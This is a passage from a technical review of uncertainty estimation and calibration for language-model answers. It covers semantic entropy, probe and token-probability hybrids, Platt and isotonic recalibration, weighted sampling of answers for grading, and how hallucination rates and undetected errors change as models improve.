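Tao and colleagues also compared each original answer with ten further samples and used the share that agreed as the confidence. For Qwen3-32B, this gave an AUROC of 0.817 and an ECE of 0.082, better than any of the signals that use a single response. For Qwen3-8B, the AUROC was 0.734, almost the same as the 0.732 from wording. Müller and colleagues found that answer frequency was the best calibrated of the signals they tested. The drawback is that the model must generate ten more answers to every question.

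Semantic entropy, which groups the samples by meaning, should help when the same answer can take many forms. For Llama-3.1-8B, Hayes and colleagues measured the following AUROCs:

| Questions | AUROC of semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.740 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.679 |
| Natural Questions | 0.629 |
| 700 hard questions, 10 samples | 0.476 |
| 700 hard questions, 20 samples | 0.486 |
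| 700 hard questions, 40 samples | 0.477 |

More samples didn't help on the hard questions, partly because the model often repeated the same wrong answer. In *Position*, Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia. The entropy of its answers is then 0, as it would be if it always answered Canberra. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a wrong answer like this a self-consistent error, but only if 15 further samples all have the same meaning. A measure based only on the spread of one model's answers can't detect such an error.

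Repetition is only part of the explanation. The program that groups answers uses a small model trained on pairs of short sentences, and Hayes and colleagues say it fails on reasoning several paragraphs long. It can put two versions of the same right answer into different groups, or two different wrong answers into the same group. This could explain why semantic entropy scored only 0.516 on GPQA for Hayes and colleagues, while answer frequency worked on GPQA for Müller and colleagues, whose tasks had final answers that were easy to compare. A builder should therefore extract the final answer before comparing samples, wherever the task allows it.

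The results for individual hard benchmarks are less informative than they look. On BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Llama got only three of the 100 questions right. Semantic entropy's score of 0.352 depends almost entirely on those three answers, so it is weak evidence that wrong answers were more consistent than right ones.

### Backing off from a probe to token probability

A probe often works better than token probability on familiar questions and worse on unfamiliar ones, so Stacey and colleagues combined them. Their hybrid back-off method measures how far a question's hidden state lies from those in the probe's training data. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how widely the training data spreads in each direction. Let $R$ be the share of training examples that lie closer to the centre than the new question does. The combined uncertainty is

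$$U = (1-W)\,U_{\text{probe}} + W\,U_{\text{token}}, \qquad W = \min(R + 0.5,\ 1),$$

where both uncertainties are ranks among the test answers, scaled from 0 to 1.

Suppose a question lies further out than 20% of the training examples, so $W$ is 0.7. If the probe ranks the answer at 0.9 and token probability ranks it at 0.4, the combined uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55. Once a question lies further out than half of the training examples, the method uses only token probability.

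The table gives prediction-rejection ratios on short answers. Token probability alone scores 0.57 for Llama and 0.64 for Gemma in every row.

| Probe's training data | Llama: probe | Llama: hybrid | Gemma: probe | Gemma: hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Mixture of other datasets | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| One dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
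| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.64 |

The hybrid avoids the probe's failures and does slightly better than either signal alone when the questions are familiar. Under the three stronger shifts, it only matches token probability. These results may be a little optimistic, because Stacey and colleagues chose between two versions of the method using SciQ, one of the three short-answer test sets. On long answers, where token probability is useless, the hybrid does worse than the probe on familiar data. The hybrid scores 0.20 with Llama and 0.03 with Gemma, while the probe scores 0.32 with both.

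Using ranks removes the overconfidence of a probe trained on saturated data. Even if the probe gives every answer a confidence between 0.98 and 0.99, the ranks still run from 0 to 1, though any mistakes in the ranking remain. But computing the ranks requires the whole set of test answers, so a program that scores answers one at a time would have to compare each with a stored collection. The ranks also can't be read as probabilities of being right.

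### Turning a score into a probability

Recalibration converts a score into a probability using a small graded sample. Platt scaling fits a curve with two numbers, $a$ and $c$:

$$p' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a s + c)}} ,$$

where $s$ is the original score. It chooses $a$ and $c$ to minimise the same cross-entropy penalty that trains a probe. Isotonic regression makes no assumption about the shape of the curve except that it never falls. It sorts the graded answers by score and starts with each answer in a group of its own. Whenever a group has a smaller share of right answers than the group just below it, it merges the two. Each group's share of right answers becomes its new confidence.

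The table shows both methods applied to the ten invented answers used earlier to illustrate the Brier score. The fitted Platt curve has $a$ = 6.9 and $c$ = −4.5.

| Original confidence | Outcome | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | wrong | 0.26 | 0 |
| 0.55 | right | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.60 | wrong | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| 0.65 | wrong | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.70 | right | 0.58 | 0.75 |
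| 0.75 | right | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | right | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 0.85 | wrong | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | right | 0.85 | 1 |
| 0.95 | right | 0.89 | 1 |

Both methods lower average confidence from 0.725 to 0.60, which matches the six right answers out of ten. But isotonic regression gives the top two answers a confidence of 1 based on just two examples. With so little data, the smoother Platt curve is safer. Hayes and colleagues keep their isotonic outputs between 0.01 and 0.99 to avoid such extremes.

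Platt scaling with a positive $a$ always gives a higher score a higher probability, so the ranking and the AUROC don't change. A negative $a$ reverses the ranking, which helps only if the original signal ranked answers worse than chance. If the score carries no information, the best $a$ is 0 and every answer gets the sample's success rate. Isotonic regression can't reverse the order of two answers, but it creates ties. For Pinocchio, the estimator that Hayes and colleagues trained, Platt scaling left the average AUROC at 0.874 on one set of test answers, while isotonic regression lowered it to 0.866. Both reduced the average ECE from 0.096 to about 0.064.

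The gains are larger when an estimator is applied to a new model. Pinocchio ranked Mistral-7B's answers well, with an AUROC of 0.828, although it had never been trained on them. But its confidence was poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.213. Recalibrating on 100 graded answers lowered the ECE to 0.080 with Platt scaling and 0.059 with isotonic regression, averaged over 25 random samples of 100 answers.

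On subject areas left out of training, Platt scaling did better than isotonic regression, cutting the ECE from 0.271 to 0.050 rather than to 0.080. Neither method restored the ability to rank answers that Pinocchio had lost on those subjects. Hayes and colleagues therefore recommend recalibration when an estimator still ranks answers well, and further training when it doesn't.

Fitting several signals at once can improve the ranking, unlike recalibrating a single score. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) trained small classifiers on the scores of many ungraded signals. For short answers they used 17, including token probabilities, stated confidence and several measures of agreement. One of the classifiers was logistic regression, which is Platt scaling with more than one input.

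With all the training data, the best combination had a higher AUROC than the best single signal in 30 of 32 tests, and gains appeared with as few as 100 graded answers. When the classifier was applied to another dataset in the same field, it still had the higher AUROC in 23 of 28 tests. Signals that need only the text of repeated answers did almost as well as the full set, while token probabilities from a single answer added little. The gains were often a few hundredths of AUROC, but the comparison was strict because the best single signal was the one that scored highest on the test data.

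### When the sample contains almost no errors

The 100 answers from Mistral-7B worked because a weak model makes many mistakes on hard benchmarks. If the target model is 97% right in actual use, 100 randomly chosen answers contain three errors on average. The chance of finding none is $0.97^{100}$, or about 5%, and the chance of finding at most one is about 19%.

A sample without errors brings back the original problem. The Platt curve has no finite best fit, because a larger $c$ always lowers the penalty, and isotonic regression returns a confidence of 1 for every score. Three errors are enough to prevent this but too few to fit a reliable curve. With three errors in 100, the true error rate could plausibly be between 0.6% and 8.5%. The builder would have to grade about 1,000 randomly sampled answers to collect 30 errors.

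Recalibrating on a random sample, even a large one, corrects confidence only on average. Suppose that 95% of users' questions are easy and the model always gets them right, while 5% are hard and it gets 40% of those right. Its overall accuracy is then 97%. If the estimator gives every answer 0.99, recalibration lowers this to 0.97 and the overall ECE becomes 0, but confidence on the hard questions still exceeds accuracy by 0.57. Recalibration can lower confidence more on hard questions than on easy ones only if the score already tends to be lower on the hard ones.

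### Choosing which answers to grade

A builder can find more errors for the same effort by grading answers that are more likely to be wrong. Hayes and colleagues ranked 1,006 answers to medical and scientific questions by Pinocchio's confidence, and nearly all of the 25 lowest were wrong. That result probably overstates how well the ranking works, because the model was right on only 55% of the questions, and some of them may have been in Pinocchio's training data, since the set is about twice as large as the matching part of the test data.

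Grading only the least confident answers would miss the most harmful errors. Among Pinocchio's 1,953 main test answers, 48 were wrong despite a confidence above 0.9. The sample therefore also has to include some confident answers, and the builder should choose answers at random within each group.

Suppose a log contains 10,000 answers, of which 300 are wrong, and the builder has time to grade 100. The estimator puts 1,000 answers into a low-confidence group and the rest into a high-confidence one.

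| Group | Answers | Errors | Graded | Errors found on average | Weight per graded answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 1,000 | 200 | 50 | 10 | 20 |
| High confidence | 9,000 | 100 | 50 | 0.56 | 180 |

This finds between ten and eleven errors on average instead of three. The raw error rate in the sample, about 10.6%, is far too high, so each graded answer needs a weight equal to one divided by its chance of selection. In the low-confidence group that chance was 50 in 1,000, which gives a weight of 20. On average, the weighted number of errors is 10 × 20 + 0.56 × 180 ≈ 300, which is the correct total. The same weights should go into the ECE and the Brier score. Unlike the extra weights that some builders put on errors in training, these weights depend only on how the builder chose the answers, not on whether the answers were right.

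The weighted estimate is unbiased but still noisy. There is a 57% chance that the 50 high-confidence answers contain no error, in which case the estimated error rate is typically about 2%. A single error among them counts as 180 errors and raises the estimate to about 3.8%. The standard error for overall accuracy is 1.4 percentage points, only slightly better than the 1.7 from 100 random answers. The main benefit of this sample is that it includes more errors at low confidence, which recalibration needs to fit that range. Finding no errors in 50 high-confidence answers would still be compatible with an error rate of up to about 6% among such answers, so a builder who relies on high confidence should grade several hundred of them.

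Whether the recalibration needs weights depends on how the builder chose which answers to grade. If the choice depended only on the score being recalibrated, the share of right answers at each score is the same in the sample as in the log, so isotonic regression works without weights. Platt scaling does too, as long as its curve has roughly the right shape. But if the builder chose answers by topic, or because repeated samples disagreed, an unweighted fit would be biased, so each graded answer's penalty should be multiplied by its weight.

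An estimator trained on saturated data may rank answers so poorly that its low-confidence group contains hardly more errors than the rest. Disagreement among repeated answers is a better guide in that case, although it misses wrong answers that the model gives consistently. The builder can look for those by comparing the answers with another model's, or by grading more answers on topics where the target model is likely to be weak. Every answer still needs some chance of being selected for grading, because weighting can't correct for a kind of answer that the builder never grades.

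## Whether the problem grows as models improve

Hager and colleagues expect the shortage of errors to get worse. As models become more accurate, estimators have fewer wrong answers to learn from, and the hard questions that could produce more errors cost more to write. People will still ask questions that the models get wrong, and estimators may miss more of those mistakes.

This argument combines three claims that could each be true without the others: errors become scarcer, estimators get worse on hard questions, and more mistakes go undetected. There is good evidence for the first, at least on older benchmarks, but much less for the second. Even if both are true, the number of undetected mistakes could fall.

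### Errors that remain, and who can use them

The testing firm Artificial Analysis ran into the shortage in its own work. In October 2026 it revised AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It removed saturated questions and added new ones, and most models' scores fell as a result. According to *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79% of the revised test's 3,000 questions correctly, leaving about 630 that it doesn't answer correctly.

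Models still make errors on factual questions, but a builder may not be able to train an estimator on them. The revision also removed questions that were in the public set. Private test sets or held-out answers now account for 60% of the firm's overall index of model ability. Withholding the answers prevents models from training on them, but it also makes them unavailable to anyone who wants to train an estimator.

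Strong models fail much more often on long professional tasks. GDP.pdf, a benchmark from the data company Surge AI, tests models on 100 professional documents totaling 4,592 pages of text, tables, charts and footnotes. In September, the top-scoring model that Artificial Analysis (2026) reported, GPT-6 Astra, fully passed only 33.2% of the tasks.

That figure is low partly because a response has to meet every criterion set by the experts. There are 1,275 criteria, or about 13 per document. If a model met each one independently with probability $q$, and each document had one task, then

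$$q^{12.75} = 0.332, \qquad q \approx 0.92 .$$

A model could therefore fail two thirds of the tasks while meeting about 92% of the criteria, or a lower share if failures cluster in the same documents. Errors would be plentiful in the training data for an estimator that judges whether a whole response is acceptable, but much rarer for one that judges single statements.

Coding agents also have room to improve. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon scored 64% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of complex command-line tasks. On FrontierCode 1.1, which tests whether a software project's maintainer would accept the model's change, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 56%.

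These error rates are high, but the benchmarks are small. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, so a model that completes 64% of them fails about 24. A builder should treat a dataset as saturated when it yields fewer than about 30 distinct errors, and 24 is already below that threshold. Each task also takes far more work to write and check than a trivia question.

Errors have become scarce mainly on short text questions, which are the easiest to grade. They remain common in long tasks and in questions about images. Even on the easy prompts that Kelly and colleagues at Google DeepMind collected, most of the wrong answers involved visual perception. A builder can train an estimator on these errors if people will use the model for similar work. They are less certain to make up for the missing errors on short questions, because probes often rank answers much less accurately when the task changes.

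### A comparison of three model sizes

The most direct evidence that estimators get worse comes from a small comparison by Hager and colleagues, who tested whether probes become less reliable as the target model gets larger. Comparing raw scores would be misleading, because larger models also get more questions right, which by itself improves an overconfident probe's Brier score. The comparison therefore used only the MMLU-Pro questions that Llama-8B, Gemma-12B and Phi-4 (14B) all got right or all got wrong. This left 780 right and 656 wrong answers for each model, an accuracy of 54.3%.

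On these 1,436 questions, the ordinary probe's Brier score rose with model size, by a lot between 8 and 12 billion parameters and a little between 12 and 14 billion. Probes trained on artificial uncertainty showed no consistent trend. Hager and colleagues conclude that the problem may worsen with scale, and that their remedy may then become more useful.

Three models are very few for such a conclusion. If size had no effect, the scores would still rise in order of size by chance one time in six. The models also come from three companies, Meta, Google and Microsoft, so they differ in architecture and training data as well as size. Their sizes span a narrow range, from 8 to 14 billion parameters, and are far below the scale of frontier models.

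Hager and colleagues also acknowledge that the questions on which all three models agree, the only ones compared, tend to be very easy or very hard. Llama-8B got 36.6% of the full test set right, including the 780 questions that all three models got right, so the test set has at least 2,130 questions. The comparison leaves out at least a third of these, including every question that one model could answer and another couldn't.

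The result may also depend on where the probe reads. A rough check uses each probe's average confidence on the full MMLU-Pro test set, estimated as before from accuracy and ECE. Suppose each probe had given that average confidence to every one of the 1,436 questions. Its Brier score would then have been:

| Target model | Confidence, after-answer probe | Estimated Brier | Confidence, before-answer probe | Estimated Brier |
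|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| Gemma-12B | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.43 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.31 |

The estimates for after-answer probes follow the published pattern of a large step and then a small one. For before-answer probes, the largest model would have had the lowest score. These estimates do not account for ranking, and they assume that confidence was about the same on the selected questions as on the rest, but they suggest that the trend holds only for after-answer probes.

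Where it does appear, size may not be the cause. Gemma and Phi-4 made fewer errors than Llama on ARC-Easy, and probably on the similar training questions too. If so, their probes had fewer errors to learn from, which fits the argument about scarce errors. But Phi-4's before-answer probe had low confidence, which doesn't fit. A better test would use several sizes from one model family and give every probe the same number of errors.

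On the full test sets, without any matching, Phi-4's ordinary probes had the lowest Brier scores of the three models on both GPQA and MMLU-Pro, at both reading positions. A user of Phi-4 would have received more accurate confidence scores than a user of the smaller Llama-8B, mostly because Phi-4 was right more often. The matched comparison measures how the probes do when the models fail equally often, which matters most to someone who will use a stronger model on harder questions.

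There is also evidence that estimators can work well on strong models when they have enough errors to learn from. Pinocchio, the estimator that Hayes and colleagues trained, ranked answers from unfamiliar proprietary models about as well as those from smaller open ones, so a stronger model's mistakes are not necessarily harder to recognise. But most of Pinocchio's benchmarks were chosen to be moderately difficult, so this result gives little evidence about what happens when the only available data is saturated.

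### Larger models' own confidence

Studies of the confidence that models themselves express are mostly more encouraging. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were better calibrated on suitably formatted multiple-choice questions. But P(IK), an estimator they trained, was often poorly calibrated on new kinds of task.

Tao and colleagues reached a similar result with 80 models in 2025. Larger models generally had better calibrated confidence and ranked their answers better, although earlier research on neural networks had linked size to overconfidence. The clearest comparison is within the Qwen3 family, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The two smallest models often ranked answers little better than chance, while the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models did best. Gains levelled off with size, and the 8-billion-parameter model was already competitive.

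Part of the improvement in calibration comes from higher accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B answered 44.9% of the questions correctly and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.361, which implies an average confidence of about 0.81. GPT-4.1 answered 79.1% correctly with an ECE of 0.176, which implies an average confidence of about 0.97. GPT-4.1 was more confident, but its ECE was lower because its accuracy was 34 percentage points higher and its confidence only about 16 points higher. On questions hard enough to bring GPT-4.1's accuracy down to Llama's, the same confidence would give an ECE of about 0.52.

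A model or an estimator can look better calibrated with each generation because the test questions have become easier for it, while its confidence in wrong answers stays the same or rises. This difficulty also led Hager and colleagues to match accuracy. Comparisons between generations should therefore report average confidence on wrong answers as well as ECE.

Calibration also depends on more than a model's size and accuracy. Tao and colleagues found that reasoning modes, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, cut the share of highly overconfident predictions by more than 20%. With reasoning on, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 gave confidence estimates about as good as GPT-4.1's, or better. Several very accurate models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1-405B, were poorly calibrated.

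In the same tests, training models to follow instructions improved both calibration and ranking in the Qwen3 family. This seems to conflict with Müller and colleagues' finding that such training made answer probabilities less reliable. The results may differ because Müller and colleagues looked only at the answer letter, not at the whole response.

Uncertainty estimators may remain weak on knowledge questions. Averaged over the 80 models, the AUROC of confidence expressed through wording was more than 10% higher in subjects such as maths and physics than in subjects such as law and history. If models improve fastest at reasoning, more of their remaining errors may be factual, and these signals are worse at detecting factual errors.

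These results don't show that a trained estimator improves along with its target model. Better hidden signals would help a probe only if it could learn to use them from its training data, and it can't if the model makes no errors on that data. But the results give builders a reason to compare a probe with the model's own stated confidence each time a new model comes out.

### How often models guess

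More recent figures come from AA-Omniscience, which lets a model decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get right:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partly correct} + \text{not attempted}} .$$

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, gets 18 wrong, gives 2 partial answers and declines the other 10. Its hallucination rate is 18/30, or 60%, although it answered only 18% of the questions incorrectly.

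Leading models differ widely on this measure. The OpenAI figures below are from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the others are from the firm's October results and current results page.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
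| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The hallucination rate doesn't rise or fall steadily with ability. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of only 8%. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model, has a net score of 67. If that is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as the scale implies, 12% of its answers are wrong and its hallucination rate is about 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate nearly triples between medium and high effort, so changing the effort setting can also greatly affect the rate.

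These figures describe when a model answers and when it declines, which depends heavily on its training and instructions. They don't measure how well a trained estimator works. In the example with 100 questions, a good estimator could give all 18 wrong answers low confidence, and a program could then withhold them, but the model's hallucination rate would still be 60%. A model with a rate of 4% would give about one wrong answer across the 30 questions it couldn't answer correctly, and an estimator might still give that answer high confidence.

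A model that declines most of the questions it can't answer produces few wrong answers for training an estimator, and those few are the ones its caution didn't prevent. The estimator will be harder to train, but it will also have fewer mistakes to catch.

Some new models have guessed much less than their predecessors. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three of the models it tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. The later figure of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from the revised set of questions,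 so it doesn't show that OpenAI's models are guessing more again.

OpenAI's own figures are far lower. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports hallucination rates of 2% for GPT-6 Astra and 9.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and says that OpenAI changed its published metrics after the launch. These rates aren't comparable with those from AA-Omniscience, but the newer model does better in both sets of figures.

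### Counting the mistakes that get through

Even if errors become scarcer and estimators get worse at catching them, fewer mistakes may reach users. With $N$ answers, an error rate $e$ and a share $m$ of errors that the estimator misses, the number of undetected mistakes is

$$U = N \times e \times m .$$

| Answers | Errors | Share missed | Undetected mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 20% | 20 |
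| 1,000 | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 90% | 45 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 90% | 45 |

In the second row, the estimator is nearly useless, but undetected errors fall by more than half because the model makes only a tenth as many errors overall. Even an estimator that missed every error would leave only ten undetected. In the third row, the error rate only halves, and undetected errors more than double. The last row has the same low error rate as the second, but people ask five times as many questions. If use grew to more than about 2.2 times its original level, the increase would cancel the gain from the better model.

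The change from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra suggests how large these effects could be. The hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51%, which, with no loss of accuracy, means at least 45% fewer wrong answers to the same questions. An estimator that missed 20% of Sol's wrong answers could therefore miss up to 36% of Astra's without letting more mistakes through. This calculation applies only to the questions in AA-Omniscience, and Artificial Analysis didn't test an estimator on either model.

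Real use could change the balance in either direction. Hager and colleagues note that strong models are more likely to receive questions they can answer than ones they can't, which keeps $e$ low. But people may also give better models harder work. If a model's error rate is 1% on its old tasks and 30% on new ones, and the new tasks make up a fifth of its use, its overall error rate is 6.8%. Most of those errors would occur on the new tasks, where an estimator trained only on the old ones is least likely to catch them.

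Each mistake also adds one to $U$ regardless of how much harm it does, whether it is a wrong date in a trivia answer or a missed exclusion in an insurance policy. Users may also check fewer answers as a model becomes more reliable, so each undetected mistake could do more damage. Hager and colleagues warn of a similar risk with better confidence estimates, which people may rely on too much when the model is still wrong.

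Neither Hager and colleagues nor Artificial Analysis measured how the number of undetected mistakes in real use changes from one model generation to the next. An organisation that replaces its model can measure this for its own users by grading random samples of the answers its program accepts before and after the change. If the share of accepted answers that are wrong falls from 2% to 1%, but the program accepts three times as many answers, users would receive 50% more undetected mistakes.
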